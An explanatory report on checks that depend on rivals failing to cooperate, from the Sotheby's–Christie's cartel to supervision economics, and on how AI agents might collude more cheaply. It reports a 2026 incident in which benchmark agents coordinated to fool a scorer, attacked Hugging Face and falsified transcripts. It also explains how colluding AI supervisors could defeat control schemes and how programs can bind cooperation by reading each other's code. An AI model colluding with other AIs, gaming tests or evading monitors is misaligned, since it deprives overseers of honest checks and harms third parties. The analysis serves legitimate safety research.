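# Competition kept on purpose as a safeguard, and what cheap coordination between AI agents would do to it

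## Why societies forbid some kinds of cooperation

Cooperation usually leaves people better off, and most law and custom encourages it, but societies forbid or obstruct some kinds. Firms may not fix prices together, students may not share answers in an exam, and many constitutions divide power between branches of government so that each has a reason to resist the others. In each case, an agreement would leave someone outside it worse off. AI researchers have taken up the subject because AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools, often on behalf of a person or firm) may become much better than people at making and keeping agreements with one another, which would make harmful agreements easier to reach along with useful ones.

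### Two auction houses and their customers

In the early 1990s, anyone with a valuable painting to auction had, in practice, two places to take it. Sotheby's and Christie's reportedly controlled more than 90 percent of the world's live auctions of art, jewellery and furniture, and they competed for sellers by undercutting each other's commission rates. The US Department of Justice reported in *Former Chairmen of Sotheby's and Christie's Auction Houses Indicted* (2001) that prosecutors had charged the leaders of the two houses with meeting between 1993 and 1999 to discuss commissions, agreeing to raise them and to publish schedules of non-negotiable rates, and settling which house would publish first. The houses also exchanged customer information so that each could check that the other was keeping to the schedule. According to an earlier Department of Justice announcement, the conspirators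 also agreed to limit interest-free loans and charitable donations, which the houses could otherwise have used to keep competing after fixing the commission.

Sellers in the United States paid the two houses at least $400 million in commissions over those years, most of which they would presumably have paid anyway. The overcharge is a better guide to the harm. CBS News put it at $43.8 million for Sotheby's sellers over six years, when a judge sentenced A. Alfred Taubman, the former chairman of Sotheby's, to a year in prison and a $7.5 million fine. Sotheby's pleaded guilty and was fined $45 million, and the two houses together faced a class-action settlement of $512 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sotheby's Fined $45 Million in Criminal Price-Fixing Case*.

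Both houses entered the arrangement willingly and kept their word well enough for it to last six years. In most other settings, people would call that good business. But the harm fell entirely on the sellers, who had no say in it.

A *check* is an arrangement that limits what one actor can do by giving another actor the power and a reason to resist or expose it. Before 1993 each auction house was a check on the other, because if Christie's charged too much, Sotheby's could charge less and had good reason to. The *protected party* is whoever the check serves other than the rivals themselves, in this case the sellers. *Collusion* is cooperation, at the protected party's expense, between actors who are meant to be rivals. A *side agreement*, such as the joint commission schedule, is the bargain, open or secret, that they strike to replace the conduct the check relies on. Economists call it a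 side contract.

Bans on collusion can protect workers as well as customers. In June 2025 the European Union fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million, as Fortune reported in *EU fines Delivery Hero and Glovo $376 million* (2025). The two had divided geographic markets between them, exchanged commercially sensitive information, and promised not to poach each other's employees. The European Commission's statement, published in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission fines Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million*, lists fewer opportunities for workers among the harms of such cartels, along with less choice for consumers and business partners.

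### The prisoner's dilemma from the prosecutor's side

The *prisoner's dilemma* is game theorists' standard model of two parties who would gain from cooperating but fail to do so. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment with it at the RAND Corporation in early 1950. In a guest lecture at Stanford that May, the Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker presented the game as a story about two prisoners, and the name came later.

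*Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) reproduces Tucker's original terms. The police charge two men with a joint offence and hold them separately. If only one confesses, he receives a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one. If neither confesses, both go free. The table below gives the first prisoner's payoff, then the second's, and adds the number of convictions the prosecutor obtains.

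| | Second prisoner stays silent | Second prisoner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner stays silent** | 0, 0 (no convictions) | −2, +1 (one conviction) |
| **First prisoner confesses** | +1, −2 (one conviction) | −1, −1 (two convictions) |

If his partner stays silent, the first prisoner gets +1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. If his partner confesses, he gets −1 by confessing and −2 by staying silent. He does better by confessing whatever his partner does, so game theorists say that confession *strictly dominates* silence. The same is true for the second prisoner, so both confess and get −1, though both would have preferred the 0 they would have got if both had stayed silent.

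*T* (temptation) is the payoff for confessing alone, *R* (reward) for joint silence, *P* (punishment) for joint confession and *S* (sucker) for staying silent alone. Any game in which *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* for both players has this structure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out. Tucker's numbers are 1, 0, −1 and −2.

In the prisoner's dilemma, joint confession is the worst outcome for the prisoners as a pair but the best for the prosecutor. Most discussions of the game treat it as a failure that needs explaining and, if possible, curing. In the encyclopedia's version of the story, the prosecutor tells the prisoners that if both confess, "I get two convictions". With Tucker's numbers, the prisoners' payoffs add up to 0 if neither confesses, −1 if one does and −2 if both do, while the prosecutor gets 0, 1 or 2 convictions. The exact match depends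 on counting each conviction as one unit, but the prosecutor does better as the pair does worse even without that assumption.

Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García point out that the third party who hands out the payoffs in the story is not neutral, since he wants the prisoners to confess. To get confessions, he bargains with each prisoner separately while the walls keep them from bargaining with each other. Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García then ask what would happen without the walls. The Coase theorem predicts that people who can bargain at no cost over clearly assigned rights will reach the outcome that is best for them jointly, which here means silence. They also consider how uncertainty, impatience and the strength of each prisoner's wish to stay out of prison might make the prediction fail.

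A prisoner who has promised to stay silent still does better by confessing, so the promise has to be binding. Suppose the two prisoners agree beforehand that anyone who confesses will suffer a penalty *f*, perhaps imposed by mutual friends. If the partner stays silent, confessing now yields 1 − *f* instead of 1, while silence yields 0. If the partner confesses, confessing yields −1 − *f* instead of −1, while silence yields −2. Once *f* is greater than 1, silence is the better choice in both cases, and the prosecutor gets no convictions instead of two. He can respond by offering a larger reward for confessing, and the prisoners can respond to that with a larger penalty.

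The auction houses had reason both to cheat on their price-fixing agreement and to confess to it. Each could have gained by quietly offering a favoured seller a discount, so they made their rates public and non-negotiable and swapped customer information to catch cheating. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that in December 1999, when the investigation seemed to have stalled, Christie's chief executive, Christopher Davidge, stepped down and gave the Justice Department incriminating documents in return for amnesty from criminal prosecution. Christie's cooperated and escaped criminal charges, while Sotheby's paid the criminal fine. These outcomes are very close to the prisoner's dilemma payoffs for a prisoner who confesses alone and for the partner who stays silent.

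Rivalry produces whatever the payoffs reward, so keeping people from cooperating benefits the public only if somebody has set those payoffs well. In Tucker's prisoner's dilemma, the prosecutor wants convictions, which are only a stand-in for justice. The payoffs don't depend on whether the two men committed the offence, so an innocent pair would have the same reason to confess.

The other caution is that ordinary trade has the same structure. In the encyclopedia's second story, Bill has a blue cap and would like a red one, while Rose has a red cap and would like a blue one. Each does better by keeping their own cap whatever the other does, but both do better if they swap than if both keep their caps. Every market has to get people past that dilemma. Two auction houses that fix commissions solve the same problem as Bill and Rose, and the four pairs of payoffs don't distinguish the two deals.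 The difference is that the auction houses' customers, who aren't included in those payoffs, pay for the commission deal.

### Three institutions that rely on rivals

*Antitrust law* (competition law, in European usage) forbids firms to agree on prices, divide up customers or rig bids. It mainly protects their customers, but also workers and suppliers. Competition should make firms work harder, since a firm that wants the business has to offer a better price or product. It also reveals information. A seller who hears offers from two competing auction houses learns something about the cost of running an auction that neither house would have volunteered. Penalties can fall on individuals as well as firms. When prosecutors indicted the former chairmen of Sotheby's and Christie's in 2001, the Sherman Act, the main American statute, allowed up to three years in prison.

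Under the *separation of powers*, the legislature, the executive and the courts compete to protect the public they govern. Their rivalry produces restraint because each branch holds something another needs, such as money, a signature or a favourable ruling, and can withhold it from a branch that overreaches. No statute bans cooperation between the branches, and a government could not pass a budget without it, so collusion is harder to identify than in a market. A legislature that approves a president's programme may simply agree with it, but one that stops investigating the president because its leaders expect favours in return has made a side agreement.

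*Adversarial procedure*, the system in which opposing lawyers argue each case before a judge or jury who did not investigate it, relies on rivalry to bring out information. Each side has a reason to find evidence that the other would rather keep hidden and to attack the weak points in the other's story. This rivalry protects the court and everyone who relies on its judgments being right. Much cooperation between opposing parties is harmless or welcome, and they often settle disputes. The court is harmed when both sides keep arguing in front of it but have privately agreed to leave something out, such as a witness whose testimony would embarrass both clients.

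### How the question reached AI research

The question of harmful cooperation entered AI research through a programme to encourage cooperation. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued that the field had concentrated on making individual systems clever and should work on helping people and machines find mutually beneficial agreements. They also warned that an advance in cooperative ability, which by definition helps those who cooperate, may hurt those they leave out. Their examples include bidders who collude in auctions and criminals who use cryptocurrencies and online reputation systems to trust one another.

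They wrote that competition can serve society by "incentivising effort, revealing private information, and efficiently allocating resources". For that reason, productive societies forbid students from sharing exam answers, journal peer reviewers from soliciting payment from authors for a good review, firms from coordinating prices, and policymakers from soliciting personal payments.

Some of the forbidden deals on this list are between rivals, such as exam candidates or firms. But a reviewer does not compete with the author, and a policymaker does not compete with the person who pays the bribe. In those cases an institution has appointed one person to judge or decide for others, and the payment buys that judgment. A bribe still replaces the conduct the institution relies on, but making rivals compete harder would do little about it, because the journal is protected by the reviewer's independence.

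Dafoe and colleagues left open the main question of when a particular gain in cooperative ability helps society on balance and when it harms it. They also asked whether economists and institutional designers could help build a general theory of when restricting cooperation does the most good. Their baseline hypothesis was that large, widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to leave people better off overall.

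Five years later, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gave the downside of cooperation more prominence by making *collusion* one of three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. It covers settings, such as markets, where agents cooperate although people do not want them to. The other two are *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, and *conflict*, in which agents with different goals fail to work together. The paper notes that collusion has no universal definition, but that it usually means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, typically in breach of a law, a rule or an ethical standard. Many writers also distinguish *explicit* collusion, which rests on communication and agreement, as the auction houses' did, from *tacit* collusion, in which each party adapts to the others without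 communicating or agreeing.

Hammond and colleagues loosen the definition of collusion to "unwanted cooperation" for AI systems, because it may be hard to say that a simple trading algorithm intends anything, and existing law may not cover what such systems do. They add that the line between explicit and tacit collusion may blur, since software can communicate in ways that don't resemble a meeting between chairmen, and two systems can act in step through a common cause without exchanging a message. In the classic cases, the parties also have to overcome a temptation to compete, whereas two AI systems might have the same goal from the start and pursue it together against the wishes of the people who deployed them.

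That last possibility matters most for safety research. Several proposed methods for controlling advanced AI use one AI system to test, criticise or supervise another. Hammond and colleagues observe that these methods rely on the systems not cooperating, and may be insufficient if the systems learn to collude unnoticed. An AI supervisor and the AI it supervises are rivals only because somebody assigned them those roles. Secrecy and illegality are poor markers of collusion, because the party that a rivalry protects can lose without either. Two branches of government can trade favours openly and legally, and two AI systems can collude without breaking any rule.

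The loss also depends on how hard such deals are to make and keep. Sotheby's and Christie's needed years of meetings, a shared timetable and a flow of customer information to maintain an agreement between just two firms, and one executive with a box of documents ended it. Which checks would fail if rivals could effortlessly bind themselves to a side agreement? What happens to those checks if AI agents can reach and keep agreements far more easily than people do?

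## How to tell whether a check depends on failed cooperation

One way to tell whether a check depends on failed cooperation is to ask what would happen if the rivals could easily make a secret, binding side agreement. If they would want one, and it would harm the party the check protects, the check is *rivalry-dependent*, meaning it holds only because such agreements are hard to make and keep.

The test is new to this report, but its parts come from the economics of collusion. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985, published as an article in 1986) studied what happens when a supervisor and the person she supervises can trade favours behind their employer's back. Later economists worked out what it costs to keep the supervisor honest. No real agreement is entirely free, secret and certain, so the test describes an extreme case. It is useful for identifying the checks that would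 weaken as agreements became cheaper.

### What stops rivals from agreeing

A check that relies on rivalry depends on failed cooperation when the rivals could both gain from the same deception. Suppose two neighbours each tell the land registry where the fence between their gardens should run. Every metre that one gains the other loses, so no false line would suit them both, and the registrar can count on either of them to object if the other exaggerates, whatever bargains they can strike. But if both gardens back onto a public lane, the neighbours can each move their back fence a metre outwards and vouch for one another. Their rivalry protects the lane only until they agree to do this.

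Groups that look like opponents can have interests that are less opposed than they seem. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, describe a legislature that regulates a monopoly without knowing its true costs and relies on an agency that sometimes discovers them. An efficient firm profits if the agency hides what it found, because the legislature then has to treat it as a firm that might have high costs. Neighbours who suffer the plant's pollution also want the agency to hide evidence, but only when it shows that the firm is inefficient, because an uninformed legislature then orders less output and therefore less pollution. Laffont and Tirole call the firm and its neighbours "objective accomplices". In their model, the firm's profit rises as the neighbours become better organised, provided that the legislature cannot shut the firm down. The firm's customers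 gain nothing from hidden evidence, because they want high output and get it only if the legislature knows the truth.

Other rivals would gain from an agreement but can't rely on one. Tucker's two prisoners are in this position, and so were Sotheby's and Christie's whenever one of them was tempted to give a discount. The checks in these cases are rivalry-dependent, which means they protect the public through *coordination cost*, the difficulty of finding partners, agreeing on terms, watching for cheating, punishing it and keeping the agreement secret.

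A check can also hold because an outside source of information would expose collusion between the rivals. Acemoglu (1994), in *Monitoring and Collusion*, considers an auditor who can hide a company's bad condition from its shareholders. If she vouches for the company and the business then fails, the shareholders can sue her. That risk remains however well she and the manager get on, because they can't bargain with a business failure. A human outsider is less dependable because they can join the agreement. Tirole remarks that a special corps to police the police does not solve everything. So if a check relies on an outside inspector, the inspector has to count as a possible party to the deal.

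### What an honest supervisor costs

Tirole's setting has three levels: a *principal*, who wants something done; an *agent*, who does it; and a *supervisor*, who sees more of the agent's work than the principal can. His examples include a government, its defence department and a contractor, as well as a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter. The supervisor and the agent can make *hidden transfers*, which are favours that the principal cannot observe or cannot prove to be part of a deal. Most are non-monetary, because money is too easy to use as evidence. For example, workers refrain from making trouble for a lenient foreman, or a contractor later hires an official who treated it well and cites the official's talent as the reason.

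Suppose a building inspector discovers that a builder has saved 100 by using thinner steel than the plans require. The *stake*, which is what the two of them together gain if the check fails, is *s* = 100. The builder would spend up to 100 to keep the inspector quiet. But favours lose value on the way, and of each unit he spends only a share *k* reaches her. The best offer he can make is therefore worth *k* × *s* to her, and she will report him if her employer pays her at least as much for the evidence:

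reward ≥ *k* × *s*

If *k* is 0.3, the builder's 100 is worth 30 to the inspector, so a reward of 30 keeps her honest. If *k* is 1, the reward has to be 100.

Laffont and Tirole write the same condition from the briber's side. Each dollar's worth of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, so *k* is 1/(1 + λ). If *k* is 0.3, the firm spends about $3.33 for every dollar's worth the agency receives. They attribute the loss to the risk of prosecution and to the form of the favours, since an official would rather have cash than entertainment that costs the same. They also include the official's concern for public service and the cost of organising the group that pays.

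A single fixed *k* is a simplification. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derive the friction from the situation and find that it depends on the size of the stake and the accuracy of the supervision, among other things.

As collusion gets cheaper, a check at first becomes more expensive to maintain, and it may keep working for as long as someone is willing to pay. The principal can also reduce what there is to gain from colluding. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature does this by giving any firm that claims high costs a contract with a weaker incentive to economise, closer to one that just reimburses its expenses. An efficient firm then gains less by passing for a high-cost one. But firms whose costs really are high make less effort, produce less and charge more.

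Nobody offers a bribe in this model, because the legislature sets the rewards so that nobody has a reason to. Society is still worse off than it would be if bribery were impossible, and the loss grows as bribery gets easier, so a clean record doesn't show that the threat of collusion is harmless. Laffont and Tirole therefore treat visible collusion as a small part of the problem and the rules that organisations adopt to prevent it as the larger part.

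### Supervision when bribes lose no value

When *k* is 1, the inspector's employer pays 100 to recover 100, so employing her is no longer worthwhile if the only purpose was to recover the builder's saving.

Laffont and Tirole's model comes close to this result. If λ is zero in their welfare formula, the reward the agency needs for exposing an efficient firm equals the profit the firm loses by being exposed. A dollar of public money costs the legislature the same whether the agency or the firm receives it, so the legislature gains nothing from having efficient firms exposed. It still gains when the agency shows that a firm is inefficient, because it can then stop weakening that firm's incentives. The firm has no reason to suppress this evidence, so the agency needs no reward to match a bribe.

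Tirole's own model assumes frictionless side agreements, and Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, explains that the answer there depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk. Suppose the inspector finds evidence at one building site in four. A reward of 100 then averages 25 per inspection. If she doesn't mind the risk, her employer can lower her fixed pay by 25, and honesty costs nothing on average. In effect, the employer sells her the business and lets her bear the losses from bad building.

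A supervisor who dislikes risk will want extra pay for accepting such a gamble, and one who can't bear any risk can't be given a reward that varies with her report. According to Mookherjee, even she is worth hiring if she has no better job to go to, because she can still produce evidence in the agent's favour, such as proof that bad ground slowed a project, which the agent has no reason to suppress. Laffont and Tirole reach a more pessimistic result about evidence against the agent because they require the supervising agency to receive at least its normal income whatever it finds, which rules out the lower fixed pay. Tirole's 1992 survey of collusion in organisations also limits what the supervisor can lose.

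These results assume that a supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. In one of Tirole's examples, a production engineer samples a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty, while the employer sees only that the pieces have arrived. The engineer can always report fewer faults than he found. He and the worker then choose the report that earns them the most together and split the money, so the employer learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire him. If some sign of quality shows up later, the employer can tie the engineer's pay to it, and supervision becomes useful again.

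The harm to the protected party may also be much larger than the stake. If the thin steel saves the builder 100 but takes 250 off the value of the building, a reward of 100 is still good value for the owner. But if the builder and inspector can bargain freely in advance, the builder can use thin steel on purpose, let the inspector find it, replace it at his own expense and take a share of the reward. Fining the builder doesn't remove this temptation when *k* is 1. Each extra unit of fine raises what he would pay for silence by one unit, so the reward has to rise by the same amount, and the pair still come out 100 ahead. The owner gets a sound building but hands over the whole stake, unless the inspector accepts lower pay beforehand.

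A bargain made before the supervisor looks can also prevent the evidence from existing. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes payment not to look. They find that the principal has to widen the gap between the supervisor's pay with and without evidence, but can ignore the problem when looking takes little effort and is likely to find something.

### Two regulators instead of one

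Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that dividing a regulator's job can make it cheaper to keep regulators honest, even if none of them cares about the public interest. The saving arises because a regulator with only part of the information about a firm has to guess how much her silence is worth to it, whereas one with all of it knows the amount and can ask for it.

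Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. One piece of evidence against the builder would cost him 100, and a second would cost him another 40. If a single inspector holds both, her silence is worth 140 to him, so with *k* at 1 she needs a reward of 140. Suppose instead that two inspectors each check half of the building. An inspector who finds evidence doesn't know whether her colleague has too. Her silence is worth 100 to the builder if the colleague has found nothing, but only 40 if the colleague has evidence and is going to report it. The most she can demand and be sure he will accept is 40, so a reward of 40 is enough for each inspector, or 80 for both.

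The result depends on Laffont and Martimort's assumption that the regulators make the offers, and that they make only *safe* ones, which the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances. An inspector willing to gamble could ask for 100. If she thought her colleague was more than 40 percent likely to have found nothing, the gamble would be worth more to her than 40, and the reward would no longer keep her honest. The builder could also upset the scheme by making an offer himself. When only one inspector has evidence, he can offer her 50 and still save 50.

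The inspectors must also fail to cooperate with each other. If they could share their findings and divide the proceeds without difficulty, they would know as much as a single inspector and could charge as much for their silence. Splitting the job is therefore itself a check that depends on rivalry.

### Ballots, signatures, bids and exams

The *secret ballot* protects the public from vote buying, a deal that the candidate and the voter would both like but that harms everyone else. Nobody can see how the voter votes, so she can take the money, vote as she pleases and tell the candidate she kept the bargain. Even if she did keep it, she can't prove it. The protection comes from the candidate's doubt about what he is buying, not from a low *k*, since money can pass between them without losing any value. If a vote is worth 100 to him and he thinks his payment has only a 20 percent chance of changing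 it, he won't pay more than 20.

Free and binding agreements would make the secret ballot useless against vote buying, and cruder methods can already get around it in part. A voter can photograph her ballot paper or fill in a postal vote in front of the buyer. The buyer can also pay opposing voters to stay at home, because he can see whether they do.

Many organisations require two people to sign any large payment. Suppose a manager wants to steal 100, and each possible co-signer would risk her job only for something worth 30 to her. If *k* is 0.3, one signature costs the manager 100, the whole amount he wants to steal. If *k* is 1, a signature costs him 30, so he could buy three and still have 10 left. A perfectly secret agreement would be even cheaper, because the co-signers would have less to fear. The rule also catches mistakes, and would still do so however easily the signatories could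 make deals, because neither gains by paying the wrong account.

In a *sealed-bid* tender, each firm bids without seeing the others' prices, and the lowest bid wins. If firms could make binding agreements without effort or expense, they would choose a winner in advance and have the others bid higher. Sealed bids make this harder, because a cartel member can secretly bid less and win the contract before the others find out. The others may be able to punish it at the next tender, which is why repeated dealings matter so much to cartels. A buyer who has her own estimate of the cost, or can find a bidder outside the cartel, keeps some protection even if the cartel's members trust each other completely.

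Exam candidates are harder to classify because their incentives depend on how the examiner awards marks. If every good script earns a good mark, two candidates who swap answers both gain, and only the invigilator and the distance between desks stop them. If the examiner marks on a curve, with a fixed number of top grades, a candidate who helps the whole room lowers her own chance of getting one. Tirole gives grading against the class average as an example of a reward that resists collusion between a teacher and a class, since the teacher can't favour everyone at once. He adds that favouritism towards a few students may survive.

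Candidates graded on a curve compete for the top grades, but they still share an interest in revising less. The curve fixes the number of top grades but not the amount of revision, so a class that could make a binding agreement would agree to do none. Everyone would expect the same grade as before for less work. The agreement would harm anyone who relies on the grades as a sign that the candidates know something.

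### Honesty and professional norms

An obvious objection to all this is that most inspectors don't take bribes, and the size of their bonus has little to do with it. They think it would be wrong, or they would be ashamed in front of their colleagues. Laffont and Tirole allow for this by counting concern for public service among the things that make favours lose value, which lowers *k*. If the discomfort is about the same for a small bribe as for a large one, it is simpler to subtract it. Let *m* be the amount that an inspector would give up to avoid acting dishonestly. The condition becomes:

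reward ≥ *k* × *s* − *m*

If *m* = 30 and *s* = 100, the right-hand side is zero when *k* is 0.3, and the inspector's conscience is enough without any reward. When *k* is 1, she needs a reward of 70. An organisation could rely on its staff's honesty for years and conclude that they are incorruptible, when nobody has been able to offer them much.

Some people won't take a bribe of any size, and for them *m* is larger than any stake. A check with enough such people can work even if it fails the test. If half of all possible co-signers are like this, a thief who needs one signature from a randomly chosen colleague fails half the time, and a thief who needs two signatures fails three times out of four. This assumes that the two co-signers' honesty is independent and that the thief can't choose whom to ask.

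Norms against bribery help less when an auditor can be influenced without a bribe. In the main part of Acemoglu's paper, the auditor and the manager have no enforceable side agreement. But the manager can dismiss the auditor, who earns more from this client than she could elsewhere, so she may keep quiet about bad news without being asked. The threat of dismissal works only if shareholders don't treat a dismissal as a bad sign in itself, so it is more credible when companies often change auditors for other reasons. Bonuses for honest reports are a poor remedy because they make the job even more worth keeping. Acemoglu finds that a flat fee combined with the threat of legal punishment works better.

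Good character can also lead people to keep a side agreement. A foreman who covers for his workers, for example, may well think of it as loyalty. Tirole lists a sense of honour, social custom and reluctance to hurt someone face to face among the reasons people keep hidden bargains that no court would enforce. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly usually took their workers' side and were poor sources of information about their own shops.

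## Why AI agents might coordinate more cheaply than people

Coordination takes five kinds of work: finding partners, bargaining, monitoring, enforcing the deal and keeping it secret. When Sotheby's and Christie's colluded, they avoided only the first, because there were just two big auction houses. They also had to enforce the deal themselves, because no court would have done it.

AI could make all five parts of coordination easier, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. AI agents have already found partners and divided up work on a large scale. The evidence that AI could make agreements easier to enforce comes mainly from mathematical proofs and small experiments. Bargaining over who gets what may not become much easier, and AI could help people detect secret deals as well as help agents make them.

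### Fast and cheap communication

People communicate slowly, and much of what they know is hard to put into words. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists this among the reasons firms can't grow without limit, along with the need to watch for staff who avoid work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers might be able to build them without any wish to avoid work. They may also be better than people at monitoring other AI agents, which can act too fast for a person to follow. Hadfield and Koh offer these as possibilities and note that there are few tests of how AI agents perform in groups.

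The largest case of coordination between AI agents on record was unintended. In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work in isolation, on a benchmark of hacking tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one agent with an impossible task left a message where other agents could see it, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to learn how the benchmark's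 automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

These agents needed almost no effort to find partners and little to explain themselves. They often understood messages so terse that the investigators doubted anyone could follow them without more context, perhaps because the readers were copies of the writer, or closely related models, working on similar tasks. They also divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. Agents invented personal mailboxes, rules for reserving shared equipment and a way to veto one another's plans.

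The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied. Another posted under a colleague's name by mistake and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them sent 429 signed messages, but at least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

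The incident is weaker evidence about bargaining and enforcement, because the agents had little to bargain over. They shared an aim, and about 95 percent of them were copies of a single OpenAI model. Each member of a cartel would profit from cheating, but few of these agents had that temptation. METR noticed no free-riding and found only a few explicit trades. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances. One that had promised to do so tried to delay, then apparently went through with it after another agent urged it to keep its promise. One researcher also told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases.

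The agents also did not keep their secret for long. METR believes that the transcripts OpenAI gave it captured a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, but every case it found was a small test. The investigators could read so much in six days only by delegating most of it to AI agents, which they describe as unreliable and possibly inclined to overstate how impressive the coordination was.

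### Copies that decide alike

Suppose Tucker's two prisoners are copies of one AI model, held in separate cells with the same information. Reasoning that leads one to confess will probably lead the other to confess too. Their choices are *correlated decisions*, which match without any communication because the deciders are copies or near-copies.

Some theorists think this gives the prisoners a reason to stay silent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". Let *p* be the probability that the other prisoner makes the same choice. A prisoner who stays silent gets 0 if the other is silent too and −2 if not, which averages −2(1 − *p*). A prisoner who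 confesses gets −1 if the other also confesses and +1 if not, which averages 1 − 2*p*. Silence is therefore better on average when *p* is above three quarters.

The argument is controversial because one prisoner's choice doesn't cause the other's, and confessing leaves a prisoner one unit better off whatever the other does. A defender of the argument can reply that a copy that reasons this way should expect its twin to do the same, which leaves both with −1. But copies might fail to cooperate for the same reason. If both find the case for confessing convincing, they will make the same decision and both be convicted.

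If copies did reason their way to silence without exchanging messages, they would avoid most of the work of keeping secrets, since an investigator would have no messages to intercept. Hadfield and Koh raise a different worry, that if firms all use copies of one agent, the copies will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, so the mistakes won't average out.

### Programs that read each other's code

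A promise to stay silent is more credible if each prisoner can see how the other will decide. Unlike a person's mind, a program's source code can be shown to others. Suppose each prisoner sends a program to choose for him, and each program reads the other's code before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

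The simplest program that works, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, compares the other program's code with its own and stays silent only if the two are identical. Two CliqueBots both stay silent, and neither player can gain by switching to another program, because a CliqueBot confesses when it meets anything else. This cooperation is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code ends it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

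A more flexible program might run the other's code to see what it would do. But if both programs do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will stay silent when it meets FairBot. FairBot stays silent if it finds a proof and confesses otherwise.

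It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each is waiting for proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, gives the answer. It states that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let A mean "the first program stays silent" and B mean "the second program stays silent", and write □A for "there is a proof of A". The argument then goes as follows:

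1. Each program stays silent if there is a proof that the other will, so □A → B and □B → A.
2. If there are proofs of both statements, both programs stay silent: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. Step 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so there is a proof of "A and B".

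Both programs find the proof and stay silent. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that step 4 only shows what the program would do if a proof of cooperation existed. The step isn't circular, because it doesn't assume that the programs cooperate.

The table shows what the program in each row gets against the program in each column, using Tucker's payoffs. PrudentBot is a version of FairBot that also requires proof that the other program would confess against a program that always confesses.

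| | Always silent | Always confesses | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always silent** | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Always confesses** | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **CliqueBot** | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **FairBot** | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **PrudentBot** | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

No program can earn more than 0 against FairBot. To get +1, it would have to confess while FairBot stayed silent, and FairBot stays silent only when it has proof that the other program will stay silent too. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium. The prisoners escape conviction without needing friends to punish a traitor, because each program's code removes the gain from betrayal.

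Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. The search for proofs would be slow, though. A version that checks proofs only up to a fixed length still works if the limit is high enough, but Barasz and colleagues admit that such programs are often very far from efficient. FairBot also doesn't account for effects on anyone outside the game, so two firms could use it to fix a price as easily as Bill and Rose could use it to swap caps.

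### Is the displayed program the one that runs?

The proof covers only the code that FairBot read, so a prisoner could display FairBot's code and then send a program that always confesses. Cryptographic signatures like those the agents used in the Hugging Face incident don't solve this, because they identify who sent a message but don't show what the sender will do next. Today's AI agents also run on neural networks with billions of parameters, which even their developers can't read the way FairBot reads code.

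An agent could get around the second difficulty by handing the decision to a short program that others can read. The agents would still need a machine or a third party that they all trusted to run it. A cartel of AI agents might be able to arrange this, but an investigator might then discover the machine or third party they used.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could write and understand such programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 84 percent of the time even after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

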